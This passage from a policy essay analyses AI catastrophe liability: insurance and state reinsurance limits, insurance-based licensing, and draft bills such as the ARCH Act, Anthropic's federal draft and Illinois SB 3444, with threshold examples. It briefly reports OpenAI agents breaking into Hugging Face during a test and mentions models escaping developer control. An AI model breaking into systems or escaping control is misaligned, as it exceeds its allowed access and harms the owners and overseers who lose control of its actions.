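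Insurance also has a limit. A $10 billion policy would pay for 10,000 deaths at $1 million each. Victims of a developer with few assets would be much better off with such a policy, but it would cover only 1 percent of the loss from a million deaths. The insurer has no more reason than the developer to care about harm beyond what it would have to pay.

A shared pool like the nuclear industry's would not fill the gap, because that pool covers 95 reactors, while there are only a handful of leading AI developers. If five developers each paid $158 million, they would raise $790 million. To raise $1 trillion, each would have to pay $200 billion after a catastrophe that had probably scared investors away from all of them.

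The state could cover losses above what private insurers will accept, a role that *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* calls "reinsurer of last resort", and charge developers a fee for it. In the example of a million deaths, the developer can pay $100 billion, which leaves the state to cover the other $900 billion. If the annual risk is one in 10,000, the fair fee is $90 million a year. Together with the $10 million a year the developer already expects to pay, that equals the full expected loss. A developer that halved its risk should pay half the fee.

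But if the true risk were one in 1,000, the fair fee would be $900 million, and officials would face heavy pressure to choose the lower estimate. If they did, taxpayers would bear much of the loss. State backing can compensate survivors, but it won't prevent the catastrophe unless the fee depends on what the developer does.

A regulator that licenses AI systems before release can refuse a dangerous one whether or not its developer could pay for the harm it might cause. Weil accepts that something like the approval process for new drugs may be necessary if near misses turn out to be rare. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024), however, Weil rejects the view of Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung that tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil objects that governments know less than developers do, and that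 even developers don't know how to build safe systems.

Weil would prefer a license that depends on insurance. The regulator would estimate the worst harm a system could do, and the developer could release the system if it found an insurer willing to cover that amount. For moderately large risks, this seems better than relying on an official to say yes or no. But no policy could pay out after an extinction, so the regulator would have to decide on those risks itself. The regulator would also need some control over testing, because harm can occur before release, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

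Criminal law can add the threat of prison. Shavell notes that people who would not be careful if only their assets were at stake may still fear it, although imprisonment is costly for society. Imprisonment is also hard to justify when nobody clearly did anything wrong.

### How current drafts define a catastrophe

Several bills treat AI catastrophes separately from ordinary accidents. They use similar numbers for very different purposes.

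| Draft | What counts | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act, a model bill for US states | 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Developers are strictly liable |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | An imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage | The government can seek to block the model |
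| Illinois SB 3444, backed by OpenAI | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Developers are protected from liability, with some exceptions |
| Illinois SB 3261, backed by Anthropic | An incident that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people | An incident reporting system informs legislators and the public |

The Future of Life Institute published Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (the ARCH bill) in July 2026. The bill declares the development of frontier AI models (roughly the largest general-purpose ones) to be abnormally dangerous, like blasting with dynamite. Victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect, and a developer could not defend itself by saying that the model acted on its own.

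Every frontier developer that contributed to the model would be liable for the whole loss and could then recover shares from the others. A developer that released a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, even if somebody else had modified the model. The bill also covers companies that control a developer's decisions about its models, which would make it harder for them to avoid liability by using a subsidiary with few assets.

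The bill sets no cap on damages, but it doesn't require insurance. If two developers with $100 billion each were jointly liable for a million deaths, victims could collect at most $200 billion of the $1 trillion owed. Removing a cap can also encourage companies to hide their assets. When Congress effectively removed the dollar limits on liability for oil spills in 1990, shippers and oil companies began rearranging their affairs to reduce their exposure. State attorneys general could seek civil penalties under ARCH, but only up to $5 million per violation unless critical infrastructure is involved.

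ARCH leaves other legal claims intact, so it wouldn't prevent punitive damages for near misses. But its strict liability begins only after a catastrophe, when the developer may already be bankrupt. Weil made the same objection to Anthropic's position that liability under an earlier California bill should depend on an actual catastrophe.

Anthropic's draft AI safety bill is about blocking dangerous models rather than compensating people for harm. Politico obtained the draft in October 2026, and *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (Neely, 2026) noted a week later that the full text was still unpublished. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes the reporting. Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent danger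 to the Commerce Department, which could then ask a judge to block the model. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

The word "imminent" could matter more than the number of casualties. A one-in-10,000 chance each year of killing a million people means 100 expected deaths a year, twice the bill's threshold, but a judge might still decide that a risk so unlikely in any given year is not imminent. The draft would also override some state AI laws. If those included liability laws, the draft could displace a state's version of ARCH without giving victims anything in return.

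Illinois SB 3444 would reduce what AI developers have to pay for catastrophes. In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), Anthropic calls the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and Weil calls the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". OpenAI says the bill reduces serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. The state senate sent the bill back to the Assignments committee in May 2026 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*).

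### The victims just below the threshold

Suppose a frontier model causes 99 deaths, each family loses $1 million, and each has a 30 percent chance of winning an ordinary lawsuit. The developer would then expect to pay $29.7 million. Under some of these bills, one more death would greatly change the total. The figures for SB 3444 assume that the bill covers this kind of death and that the developer published the required safety documents and was not reckless.

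| Law | Expected payment for 99 deaths | Expected payment for 100 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tort law | $29.7 million | $30 million |
| ARCH | $29.7 million | $100 million |
| Illinois SB 3444 | $29.7 million | Nothing |

Under ARCH, a family's expected compensation rises from $300,000 to $1 million if another person dies, so the developer would have reason to spend up to $70 million disputing whether its model caused one of the deaths. Under SB 3444, the developer would be better off if one more person died, much as an attacker in Kent could owe less for killing a man than for maiming him.

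ARCH counts deaths from all of a developer's models over any 12 months, so separate accidents can add up to a catastrophe. This is fairer than requiring a single disaster, but each family must prove that the developer's models killed their relative and at least 99 other people, whose medical records and chat logs the family may never see. The categories of harm don't combine, so 99 deaths and 499 serious injuries would not be enough. A chatbot whose medical advice killed 40 people would not qualify, although an attack on a power grid that killed as many could, as disruption of critical infrastructure.

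Families below the threshold could still sue for negligence or a defective product. A companion bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), would help by confirming that frontier models are products, but families would still have to show that the model was defective.

A threshold exempts everyday mistakes from strict liability, which may make the bill easier to pass. It makes more sense in Anthropic's draft than in a law that decides who gets paid, because a government needs some minimum level of danger before it blocks a product. ARCH relies on the rule for dynamite, which has no threshold. Someone hit by flying rubble can claim from the company that set off the explosion even if nobody else was hurt.
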